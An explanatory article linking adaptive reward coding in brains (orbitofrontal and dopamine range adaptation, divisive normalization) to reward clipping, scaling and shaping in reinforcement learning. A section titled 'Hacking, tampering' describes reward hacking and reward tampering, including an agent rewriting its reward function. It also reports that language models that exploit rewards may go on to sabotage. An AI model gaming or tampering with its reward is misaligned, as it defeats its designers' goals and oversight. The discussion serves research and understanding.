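# Adaptive value coding in brains and reward normalization in learning agents

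## What does it mean to rescale reward?

Adaptive value coding is the process by which many reward-sensitive neurons change their sensitivity to suit the rewards currently available. A neuron's firing rate is limited, so if it used one fixed scale for everything from a sip of juice to a feast, everyday differences in reward would change its firing only slightly. Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from numerical feedback, also rescale reward, but mainly to keep learning stable, because a network that learns well from rewards near 1 may learn badly when it receives a reward of 1,000. Both practices are called normalization, but the effect on behaviour depends heavily on which quantity is rescaled.

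### Reward, value and advantage

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Training adjusts the agent to increase this reward over time. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with a discount on later ones. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 4 on successive steps give a return of 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24. Value is the expected return from a situation, or from an action in that situation, so a chess move that wins nothing immediately can still have a high value. The best policy has the highest expected return.

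Agents have to learn values from experience. The simplest rule, which Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, takes as his starting point, is

V ← V + α(R − V)

Here V is the current estimate, R is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference R − V is the reward prediction error. Suppose an option always pays 10, the estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first error is 10, which moves the estimate to 1. The next error is 9, which moves it to 1.9. The errors shrink as the estimate approaches 10, and learning stops when the reward is fully predicted. If the option pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, the estimate hovers around 5.

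Many rewards arrive long after the action that earned them. Temporal difference learning handles this delay by replacing R in the rule with R + γV(next state). The estimate for each state then depends partly on the estimate for the next one, so a distant reward gradually affects the estimates for earlier states over many trials. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) sets out the standard form of this method.

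Other methods adjust the policy directly and make actions that turned out well more likely. A reward of 5 is good where the usual reward is 2 but bad where it is 9, so these methods compare each result with a baseline. The advantage is how much better an action did than that baseline. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines it exactly as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of the state when the agent follows its policy. In practice, designers have to estimate the baseline, for instance by averaging the scores of several attempts at the same task.

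### Dopamine and the orbitofrontal cortex

The prediction error, R − V, has a well-known counterpart in the brain. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques behaved much like R − V (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). The neurons fired more when a reward was unexpected, less when an expected reward didn't come, and at their usual rate when a fully expected reward arrived. Later experimenters tested whether this signal causes learning by stimulating dopamine neurons in rats with light. The stimulation made the rats learn about a cue they would normally have ignored because another cue already predicted the reward.

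The match is far from complete. Dopamine release also ramps up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the classical rule does not predict, and dopamine contributes to learning in experiments without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either substantially improve the prediction error account or abandon it. For now, the account works best as a description of one pathway, from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens.

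The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just behind the eyes, seems to encode something closer to value itself. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes three groups of neurons there in monkeys. Some track the value of an individual offer, some the value of whichever option the animal chose, and some the identity of the chosen good. Electrically stimulating the region alters choices, so its activity contributes to them. The region's function is still disputed, and Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, compares the value theory with a rival theory that the region represents the structure of the current task. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage still learn which new objects lead to food, which counts against the idea that the brain stores values there. But they do badly when a value changes. After eating their fill of one food, they tend to keep picking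 the object that leads to it. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, add that neurons there encode the value of the attribute a monkey is attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. "Value neuron" therefore means a cell whose firing tracks some aspect of value in some task.

### Where rescaling can happen

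An agent might have to choose between a sure reward of 3 and a coin toss that yields 10 or nothing. The toss averages 5, so an agent that maximizes average reward should take it. A designer or a brain can rescale reward at three points in the process that leads to this choice.

One is **the reward being maximized**. Suppose the designer clips rewards at 1, so that anything larger counts as 1. The sure option now pays 1, while the toss pays 1 or nothing and averages 0.5. The agent learns to take the sure option, which is the right choice for the clipped rewards but gives up an average of 2 points of real reward per choice. No later stage can recover the difference, because 3 and 10 both arrive as 1. The best-known case is an early system for Atari games. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that clipping in that system amounted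 to optimizing how often rewards came instead of their sum.

Rescaling can instead act on **the internal code for value**. The rewards stay as they are, but the agent stores its estimates in smaller units, say tenths of the original, and a readout multiplies them by 10 again. The network stores the sure option as 0.3 and the toss as 0.5, and the readout recovers 3 and 5. If much larger rewards turn up and the designer's algorithm moves the scale from 10 to 20, the stored 0.5 now reads as 10, although the agent has learned nothing new about the toss. Pop-Art, a method from van Hasselt and colleagues, prevents this by adjusting the last layer of the network at the same moment, which halves the stored figure to 0.25 so that it still reads as 5. This adjustment is called output preservation. Range adaptation in neurons, the change in sensitivity that fits a cell's firing range to the values available,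 looks like rescaling of this kind, and it leaves choices unchanged only if later stages of the brain adjust to match.

The last place to rescale is **the size of the learning update**. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) divides the prediction error by an adaptive factor σ, which turns the simple rule into V ← V + α(R − V)/σ. If σ is steady, the estimates still move toward 3 and 5, but in smaller or larger steps. Step size matters a great deal in a deep network. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that under ordinary training, doubling the target values quadruples the updates to the lower layers, and a large enough update can move the network into a region where its errors are high.

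Changing the update can still cause problems. If σ differs between tasks, some tasks influence a shared network more than others. Clipping the error also has a different effect from dividing it. If the error is clipped to between −1 and 1, the coin toss raises and lowers the estimate by α equally often whenever the estimate is between 1 and 9, so the estimate has no tendency to move towards 5.

### Which changes leave the best policy alone

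Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. It scales all returns equally, so their order stays the same. But it can change how consistently an agent chooses the best option. Skalse and colleagues describe a common kind of policy that picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's advantage and β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. If two actions differ in advantage by 1 and β is 1, the agent takes the better one 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 10 raises this to over 99.99%, so the agent almost stops exploring.

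Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, that amount is 10. In a task that ends, adding or subtracting a constant can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can finish in one step for a reward of 3, or take three steps for rewards of 1, 1 and 2, with no discounting. The long route is better because it returns 4. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes the short route better, because the long route loses 3 in total and the short route loses only 1. De Asis and colleagues point out that an agent learns to end episodes as fast as it can if a large enough constant is subtracted, and to prolong them if one is added. Their fix for discounted tasks treats the end of an episode as an endless run of zero rewards and subtracts the constant from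 those too. It does this by subtracting b/(1 − γ) from the final reward, where b is the amount subtracted from every other reward.

That repair is a special case of potential-based shaping, which adds hints to a reward without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), fixed at zero for states that end the task, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Along any path the added terms cancel, except the one for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the result along with a converse. If the designer can assume nothing else about the environment or its rewards, these are the only additions to individual transitions that are sure to preserve the best policy, apart from the usual scaling and shifting.

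Nonlinear compression has no such guarantee. The sure 3 and the coin toss for 10 or nothing show how little it takes:

| Change to every reward | Sure option | Average of the toss | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | Toss |
| Divide by 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Toss |
| Add 2 | 5 | 7 | Toss |
| Take the square root | 1.73 | 1.58 | Sure |
| Clip at 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Sure |

Taking the square root preserves the order of the rewards but still reverses the choice. Order alone determines the best option when each option has one certain payoff. When an agent must average over uncertain outcomes or add up rewards over time, the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter, and compression shrinks the large gaps most.

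Compression can also make a learner prefer one of two options with the same average reward. Louie models the brain's response to reward as U(R) = Rⁿ/(σⁿ + Rⁿ), a curve that flattens for large rewards, where σ is the reward that produces half the maximum response. He had simulated learners choose between a sure 20 and an even chance of 40 or nothing. Learners with σ = 20 preferred the sure reward, while those with σ = 60 preferred the gamble. With n = 2, for example, the sure reward is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.4 at σ = 20, but they are worth 0.10 and 0.15 at σ = 60.

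### Hacking, tampering and the agent's own goal

A compressed reward is a stand-in for the reward the designer cares about, so optimizing it can lead to reward hacking, which means earning high measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The standard example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect bonus items instead of following the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if changing the policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other.

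Skalse and colleagues give an example that applies directly to clipping. A robot can clean an attic worth 1, a bedroom worth 1.5 and a kitchen worth 3, but its reward function counts each room as 1, as clipping at 1 would. The robot therefore ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen (true value 3). If the kitchen were worth 2, this simplification would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if policies may choose at random in any proportion, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

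By that standard, nearly every nonlinear rescaling is hackable, so it doesn't indicate how much damage to expect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes that hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the stand-in earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. This definition is probably more useful for judging a clipped reward. Hacking can also cause harm beyond a lower score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, cites evidence that models that learn to exploit rewards in training may go on to worse behaviour, including sabotage.

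Reward tampering is interference with the process that produces the reward, or with the information that process reads. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for bringing diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The agent tampers if it rewrites its reward function to count rocks and then piles them up, or if it feeds the function a false picture of the goal area. An older name for tampering is wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected food and sleep. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming a reward function, whereas Skalse and colleagues consider it a special case of reward hacking.

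Everitt and colleagues assume an agent that optimizes the reward it observes, which gives it an obvious incentive to tamper with that reward. Training may not produce such agents. During training, a program outside the agent computes a reward for its actions, and the learning algorithm strengthens whatever in the network led to the better ones. The trained network need not have reward as a goal, and it keeps acting when nobody computes rewards any more. Alex Turner makes this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it chose the reward signal over the pizza.

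Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning. An agent that predicts the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction does pursue reward, more or less by construction. Language models are a harder case, since they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen a tendency to seek it. Rescaling reward changes how attractive each future option is to an agent that pursues reward, including tampering, whereas in an agent that reward has only shaped, it changes which habits training strengthens and how fast, and has no further effect when training ends.

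## How do neurons adjust to the range of rewards on offer?

Most of the evidence for rescaling in the brain concerns the internal code for value. The usual explanation starts with neurons' limited firing rates, but noise also matters, because the spike count varies even when the offer is the same. The Poisson model, a common approximation, assumes that the variance of the spike count equals its mean.

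Suppose a neuron can fire at most 40 spikes per second and has a fixed code that spreads offers of 0 to 100 drops evenly over that range. Each drop adds 0.4 spikes per second. If today's offers all lie between 0 and 10 drops, the neuron uses only the lowest tenth of its range. An offer of 5 drops produces an average of 2 spikes in a second, and an offer of 10 drops produces 4. Someone who sees both counts and guesses that the higher one belongs to the larger offer, tossing a coin for ties, will be right about 79% of the time. If the neuron spread its whole range over 0 to 10 drops instead, the averages would be 20 and 40, and the guess would be right more than 99% of the time. But a neuron permanently set to the narrow range couldn't distinguish between offers above 10 drops, because they would all produce the same 40 spikes.

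Efficient coding is the idea, from research on the senses, that neurons adjust their responses to the inputs they usually receive so that a limited number of spikes conveys as much information as possible. A single sensory neuron conveys the most information when its response to each input is proportional to the share of inputs that are no larger (the cumulative distribution). The neuron therefore uses most of its firing range for common inputs.

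However, conveying information is only one possible goal of a neural code. *Adaptation Properties Allow Identification of Optimized Neural Codes* (Rast and Drugowitsch, 2020) shows mathematically, in a general setting, that codes optimized for different goals adapt to a new set of inputs in qualitatively different ways, and that limits on total firing also change how they adapt. Calling a neuron's code for reward efficient is therefore not very informative unless the goal is specified.

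### Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex

In 2009 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa reported range adaptation in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. The firing rate of value-coding cells there changed roughly linearly with value, and the slope was inversely proportional to the range of values on offer. For example, a cell whose rate changes by 20 spikes per second across the whole range would change by 5 spikes per second per unit of value when the range is 0 to 4, but by only 2 when it is 0 to 10. According to the review by Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, this held both for cells that track the value of one juice on offer and for cells that track the value of the chosen juice, whether their firing rose or fell with value.

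Kobayashi, Pinto de Carvalho and Schultz (2010), in *Adaptation of Reward Sensitivity in Orbitofrontal Neurons*, tested individual cells with two sets of rewards that had the same average. At the start of each trial, a picture signalled whether the juice would come from a narrow set of volumes (0.20, 0.34 or 0.48 ml for one of the two monkeys) or a wide set (0.06, 0.34 or 0.62 ml). A second picture then signalled the exact volume. They counted each cell's activity in each period of the trial as a separate response, and found 149 responses that varied with volume. In 38 of these, about a quarter, activity changed significantly more steeply with volume for the narrow set than for the wide one. In none did it change significantly less steeply.

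That quarter may be an underestimate, since each response had to pass a statistical test on its own, and the average across the population adapted too. But some cells clearly kept one scale, including one illustrated by Kobayashi and colleagues that had parallel slopes under the two sets. In one monkey, 34% of value-coding responses adapted, compared with 13% in the other.

Adaptation took time even though the first picture in every trial indicated which set was in use. It was more prominent when one set was used for a long block, 28 trials on average, than when the sets alternated more often. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that neurons adapt partially from trial to trial, but that full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

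These experiments did not show which feature of the range matters. A cell could adjust to the largest value, the smallest value or the distance between them, and these are hard to tell apart if the smallest value is always zero. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Partial adaptation to the value range in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded from two monkeys in sessions with two blocks of trials and changed the value range of each juice between blocks. The cells adapted partially to both the maximum and the minimum.

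A cell that adapts only partially to the minimum offer leaves part of its firing range unused. If offers run from 5 to 10, a fully adapted cell would fire at its lowest rate for an offer of 5, while a partially adapted cell would fire above its lowest rate. In simulations by Conen and Padoa-Schioppa, raising this minimum response made choices more variable and lowered the average payoff. But other cells fire less as value rises, so their lowest rate corresponds to the best offer. When the simulated population included both kinds of cell, the average payoff was highest when the range was intermediate, not when it was narrowest.

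The evidence from rats is weaker. Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards*, analysed 659 neurons from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of three rats. On each trial, a rat chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a gamble, with amounts from 6 to 48 microlitres. If a neuron scales its response to each reward by recent rewards, it should respond less to a win that follows a win than to a win that follows a loss. The researchers therefore looked for neurons in which the current and previous outcomes affected firing in opposite directions. They found 81 and describe the fraction as about 15%, although 81 of 659 is about 12%.

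Another 99 neurons responded to both outcomes in the same direction, which doesn't fit adaptive coding. So only 45% of the 180 neurons with both effects fitted the hypothesis, when about half would if the two directions were unrelated. For the amount of water, 30 of 79 fitted. The test also considered only whether the last trial was a win or a loss, so it measured sensitivity to recent history and not to the range on offer. The rat result is probably best treated as compatible with adaptation, not as a second demonstration of what Padoa-Schioppa found in monkeys.

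### The slope that earns the most

An animal choosing between juices needs to pick the better one, and information is useful only if it helps with that. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, therefore asked which code would bring the highest average payoff, where the payoff is the value of the option the animal picks. In their model, one group of cells fires in proportion to the amount of juice A and another in proportion to the amount of juice B. A later stage weights and adds up each group's firing, and the animal chooses the juice with the larger total. Firing is noisy, and averaging over more cells does not remove the part of the noise that cells in the same group share.

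Under these assumptions, and with response lines that have to be straight, the average payoff is greatest when

t = ν/Q

where t is the slope of a cell's response, ν is its maximum firing rate and Q is the largest amount of its juice on offer. This is complete range adaptation. A cell with a maximum of 40 spikes per second should add 4 per drop when offers go up to 10 drops, and 8 per drop when they go up to 5.

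A simplified case shows why. Let the two offers be worth a and b, let both groups of cells have slope t, and let the later stage divide out the slope so that a change of scale does not bias the choice. The chance of picking the better offer then depends on the difference in value relative to the noise:

(a − b) / √(c(a + b)/t)

Here c is a constant that reflects the noise the cells share. A steeper slope shrinks the denominator without changing the numerator, so steeper is better until the largest offer drives the cells to their maximum firing rate, which happens at a slope of ν/Q. The benefit grows only with the square root of the slope, so a slope ten times too shallow makes the noise about 3.2 times as large relative to the difference between the offers.

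The theory also predicts that choices should become less consistent as the range widens, because even a fully adapted cell then has fewer spikes per unit of value. Rustichini and colleagues measured consistency by the steepness of the curve relating a monkey's choices to the amounts on offer. A monkey that nearly always takes the better juice has a steep curve. Steepness fell as the range grew, with a correlation of −0.41 across 73 sessions in one monkey and −0.26 across 91 sessions in the other. These correlations are modest, so other factors evidently affected consistency too.

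Rustichini and colleagues show that straight response lines are a poor choice for this task. Suppose juice A always comes as a single drop, and one drop of A is worth two of B. The animal only needs to know whether the offer of B exceeds two drops, so the best B cell would be silent below two and fire at its maximum above two. Most of the experimental sessions were close to this case. When a monkey chose between two juices, at least one came as a single drop in 96% of sessions.

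Across 447 responses, the average curve was close to a straight line, with a slight upward bend. The cells' responses did not follow the cumulative distribution of offers, which would have carried the most information. In one session, a monkey saw offers of 0, 1, 2 and 3 drops of juice A on 39, 169, 19 and 20 trials, respectively. A cell matched to that distribution would use 68% of its response range on the step from zero to one drop, and only 8% on the step from one to two. The response of the cell recorded in that session rose roughly evenly with the number of drops.

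The slope of the neurons' response therefore adapts to the range of values, while the response stays linear. Rustichini and colleagues tried to estimate how each of these properties affects the value an animal obtains, using a measure called fractional lost value. It is 0 if the animal always takes the better offer and 1 if it chooses at random. If the better offer averages 4 and random choice would average 3, a score of 0.05 means that the animal averages 3.95. The monkeys chose the worse offer on 8.7% of trials, but mostly when the two offers were close in value, and their mean fractional lost value was only about 0.05. Linear coding can account for at most that much loss, since the figure includes losses from all causes.

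The benefit of adaptation is harder to measure because researchers cannot switch it off and observe how the monkey's choices change, so Rustichini and colleagues simulated choices with shallower curves. Dividing the steepness by 2 raised the mean fractional lost value to 0.15, and dividing it by 10 raised it to 0.55.

The reliability of these figures depends on how far steepness would fall without adaptation, which the simulation assumes rather than estimates. By the square-root relation above, halving the steepness corresponds to a code spread over a range four times too wide, and dividing it by 10 corresponds to a range a hundred times too wide. A factor of a hundred is not absurd for an animal with a single fixed scale for everything it will ever value. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai give the example of a person who chooses between ice creams on one occasion and between cars on another. But for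 moderate changes in range, the benefit is closer to the smaller figure.

Explanations for why the shape stays fixed are speculative. To have a step in the right place, a cell for juice B would need to reflect how much the animal likes juice A, whereas a straight-line response requires only the range of B. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favored straight lines because valuing each juice independently of the alternative makes preferences consistent, so an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They also calculate that a nearly straight curve that bends slightly upward is optimal if all combinations of offers are equally likely. That curve fitted the recorded cells about as well as a straight line did.

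The account so far assumes that orbitofrontal cells receive values and pass them on, much as the retina passes on light intensity. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* disputes this and calls the neural basis of range adaptation "virtually unknown". It proposes instead that the cells construct value by weighing attributes such as possible gains and losses. If so, a change in slope could come from how the cells combine those attributes, and the analogy with sensory neurons would be much weaker.

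### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine neurons adapt faster than orbitofrontal cells, and they rescale a different quantity, the reward prediction error. In *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons*, Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) trained two monkeys to associate pictures with juice. For one monkey, each of three pictures signaled an even chance of receiving juice, in amounts of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.50 ml. When the juice came, it exceeded the expected amount by 0.025, 0.075 or 0.25 ml, a tenfold range. The 57 recorded neurons responded almost identically in all three cases.

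The neurons could respond differently to these volumes. When Tobler and colleagues delivered the same three volumes without a picture to predict them, 43 of 55 neurons fired significantly more for the largest than for the smallest. The result was similar in the second monkey with pairs of nonzero volumes.

Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, summarizes the pattern as a prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the predicted rewards:

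(R − V)/σ

For an even chance of 0.50 ml or nothing, V and σ are both 0.25, so the arrival of the juice gives a signal of 1. For 0.05 ml or nothing, both are 0.025 and the signal is again 1. Tobler and colleagues at one point suggest that the brain divides by the variance, but that would make the response to the smallest reward ten times the response to the largest. Their design can't distinguish dividing by the standard deviation from dividing by the range, because with two equally likely outcomes the range is always twice the standard deviation.

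The pictures came in an unpredictable order, so each neuron's sensitivity must have changed in the two seconds between picture and juice. A running average of recent rewards could not do this, so the scale has to come from what the monkey has learned about each picture. The neurons' response to the picture increased with the average amount of juice it predicted, from nothing up to 0.25 ml. Dopamine firing therefore reflects the size of the reward earlier in the trial, and only the later response to the juice is on the adjusted scale.

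Brain scans suggest that something similar happens in people, though more slowly. Diederen, Spencer and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, had volunteers predict the size of upcoming rewards that varied a little or a lot. Activity in the midbrain and the ventral striatum, which receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, rose more steeply with the prediction error when the rewards varied less. The midbrain took time to adapt. Scans measure blood oxygen rather than spikes, so they can't show whether single neurons changed their sensitivity.

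Dividing by one number treats all dopamine neurons alike. *Reward prediction error neurons implement an efficient code for reward* (Schütt, Kim and Ma, 2024) instead derives the response curves that let a whole population convey the most information about reward, given a limit on its expected firing. Each curve in the theory is S-shaped, with a midpoint where the neuron fires at half its maximum rate. In the best arrangement, the midpoints are spread over the rewards that occur, and the curves are steepest where rewards are most common.

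Neurons with high midpoints should also have higher maximum firing rates, in proportion to 1/(1 − P)^α, where P is the share of rewards below the midpoint and α is a number between 0 and 1. These neurons fire strongly only for rare, large rewards, so a high maximum adds little to the total number of spikes. Schütt and colleagues fitted an α of about 0.67 to data from mice. With that value, a neuron with its midpoint at the 90th percentile of rewards should have roughly three times the maximum rate of a neuron with its midpoint at the median.

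Schütt and colleagues checked the theory against two published sets of recordings. In the first, mice received one of seven amounts of reward on each trial. As the theory predicts, among 39 dopamine neurons, those that needed a larger reward to exceed their resting firing rate had higher maximum rates (a correlation of 0.64) and shallower curves (−0.55). The researchers believe nobody had reported either pattern before. The measured curves were shallower overall than the theory predicts, perhaps because of noise in the neurons' inputs. But the mice experienced only one distribution of rewards, so these data show that the code suits its environment, not that it changes when the environment does.

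The second set tests that directly. Two macaques saw pictures that each stood for one of two reward distributions with the same average, one with most rewards near the middle and one with rewards spread evenly. The theory predicts steeper responses for the bunched distribution, and 31 of 40 neurons had them, compared with 39 of 40 in the simulated population. The direction of the effect follows from the theory, but its size is not an independent prediction because Schütt and colleagues had fitted three parameters to these same slopes.

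They also show how neurons could arrive at such a code without information about the full range of rewards. The midpoint of a neuron's response curve moves up by a fixed step after a reward above it and down by a different fixed step after a reward below it. If the upward step is nine times the downward one, the midpoint settles where nine in ten rewards fall below it, because the upward and downward movements balance only there. A second rule makes the curve steeper whenever a reward falls on its sloping part and shallower whenever a reward falls outside it. When rewards bunch more tightly around a neuron's midpoint, more of them land on the slope, and the neuron becomes more sensitive.

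In a doctoral thesis, Sousa (2024) extended this approach to the timing of rewards, proposing that dopamine neurons jointly encode how large future rewards may be and how soon they may come, with an efficient code that adapts to the statistics of the environment. The supplement to the journal article that followed, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, 17 of them from one animal, which is a small sample for inferring the code of a whole population.

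*Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues, 2026) fits less easily with the idea of a single scale for everything an animal or person might receive. The researchers scanned 26 people who were learning which symbols tended to win a point. In some blocks, the only outcomes were a win or nothing. In others, a separate pair of symbols could also lose them a point, which doubled the range of outcomes. If the brain adjusted its sensitivity to that whole range, each unit of reward prediction error should have produced a smaller response in the blocks with possible losses, but it produced a larger one in the caudate, a part of the striatum.

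Carvalheiro and colleagues did not set out to test range adaptation, and they suggest that punishments may lower the point of comparison for rewards or heighten attention. The brain may also keep a separate scale for each pair of symbols, as Tobler's monkeys seem to have done for each picture. The range for the winning pair would then be the same in both kinds of block, and adaptation would predict no difference between them.

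## Does the brain divide by the total or by the range?

The orbitofrontal recordings suggest that neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer. Many neuroscientists describe value coding with a different formula, in which the brain divides each value by the total of the values around it. Both formulas make the internal value of a reward depend on its context, and in many experiments they predict the same choices. Their predictions differ most clearly when someone adds another option.

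### The two rules

The general form of divisive normalization is

U(i) = K × R(i)ⁿ / (σⁿ + ΣR(j)ⁿ)

R(i) is the reward from option i, the sum runs over every option in the context (including i), and K is the maximum response. Researchers first proposed the formula to explain the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex, according to *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*. The exponent n determines how strongly the largest value dominates. If the options are worth 50 and 14 and σ is zero, the better one gets 78% of the total response when n is 1 and 93% when n is 2. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) puts the measured exponent at roughly 2 to 4, while Louie gives a typical range of 1 to 3.5.

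The additive constant σ is called the semi-saturation constant because a single option worth σ produces half the maximum response. With n = 1, K = 1 and no σ, the rule multiplies each reward by one over the total, a multiplier that grows without limit as the total approaches zero. A lone option worth 0.01 would get the full response of 1, just like a lone option worth 1,000. Setting σ = 10 keeps the multiplier from exceeding one tenth, and the two options then get 0.001 and 0.99. The constant also controls how much context matters. If σ is far larger than the total, the denominator barely changes when options are added or removed, so the code is close to a fixed scale.

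*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) derives this formula (with n = 1) from a shared limit on activity. It assumes that a group of cells has a fixed amount of activity to share, that the group holds some in reserve, and that the benefit of each cell's activity is proportional to the cell's input times the logarithm of that activity. The best allocation then follows the divisive rule. With inputs of 50 and 14 and a σ of 36, the two cells use 50% and 14% of the available activity, and 36% stays in reserve. Under a different assumption about the benefits and drawbacks of activity, the best allocation divides by the square root of the summed squares. The derivation therefore makes division a sensible response to limited activity, but it can't establish that reward-coding cells divide by this particular total.

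Range normalization is simpler:

U(R) = (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

The range rule converts the worst reward in the context to 0 and the best to 1. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change these values. Under simple division (n = 1, σ = 0), adding 100 to rewards of 50 and 14 would lower the value of the better one from 0.78 to 0.57. The range rule also works with losses. It converts a gain of 10 to 1 and a loss of 10 to 0, while simple division fails because the total is zero. But the range rule fails when every reward is the same, because it then divides zero by zero.

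Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, designed four sets of options to separate the rules. Simple division and the range rule turn the average rewards into these values:

| Context | Average rewards | Simple division | Range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, two options | 50, 14 | 0.78, 0.22 | 1, 0 |
| Narrow, three options | 50, 32, 14 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.15 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
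| Wide, two options | 86, 14 | 0.86, 0.14 | 1, 0 |
| Wide, three options | 86, 50, 14 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.09 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

Under division, adding the option worth 32 lowers the normalized value of the best narrow option from 0.78 to 0.52, although that option is still worth 50, whereas under the range rule its normalized value stays at 1. Division also gives the 50 from the narrow pair a higher normalized value than the 86 from the wide set of three. Adding a constant σ to the denominator or using a higher exponent makes the drop smaller but doesn't reverse it. With σ = 50, for example, the best narrow option falls only from 0.44 to 0.34.

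### Evidence for division

Louie, Grattan and Glimcher reported divisive coding of reward in the monkey parietal cortex in 2011. Neurons in parietal and premotor areas signal the value of an action relative to the other actions currently available, according to *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* (Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie, 2018). A cell that responds to a leftward eye movement would therefore fire less for the same juice if a rightward movement also earned a large reward. Researchers using brain scans and scalp electrodes have found similar relative coding in the human parietal cortex.

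Division may extend to brain areas closer to movement. In *Normalization by valence and motivational intensity in the sensorimotor cortices*, two monkeys gripped a handle after cues that signalled one of four levels of reward for success and one of four levels of punishment for failure. The paper reports strong evidence of divisive normalization in premotor, motor and somatosensory cortex.

These areas prepare and control actions, so the findings might reflect competition between movements more than the coding of reward. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, looked for division in a region more closely associated with value. Two monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of water and an even chance of a different amount. The researchers fitted the equation

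firing rate = Rmax × (β + V1) / (σ + V1 + V2)

where V1 is the value of the option that makes the cell fire more, V2 is the value of the other option, and β allows for firing when there is nothing on offer. Typical fitted values were about 20 spikes per second for Rmax, 80 microlitres for β and 90 for σ. With these figures, a cell whose preferred option is worth 120 microlitres fires at about 15 spikes per second when the alternative is worth 60, and at about 9 when the alternative is worth 240.

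This equation fitted better than a range rule, a simple difference between the two values, and a fraction without the constant in the denominator. It explained about 40% of the variation in average responses across the 20 pairs of options. But Yamada and colleagues compared the models only on 81 responses that had already passed a test for relative coding, which required firing to rise with one option's value and fall with the other's. Of the 101 neurons they analysed, 48 passed the test in at least one part of the trial. The comparison therefore shows which relative rule best fits the responses that passed, but gives little evidence of how common division is in the region.

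The same cells were much less sensitive to value when a colour cue indicated which option the monkey had to take. Sensitivity did not drift during these forced trials and rose as soon as free choice began, so slow adaptation to the rewards is unlikely to explain the difference. The divisive equation still fitted better than the three alternatives, but less well than before. Division in this region may therefore depend on the animal having a choice.

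Division can also act over time if the denominator includes past rewards. Hocker and colleagues used this version to search for adaptive neurons in rats. In it, the brain divides value by an average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. Their results were mixed, but monkeys' choices offer some support for the idea. Zimmermann and colleagues gave two monkeys a fixed set of test choices between juices, mixed in with other choices whose amounts varied either a little or a lot around the same average. On the test choices, the monkeys picked the better option more consistently when the other amounts varied less.

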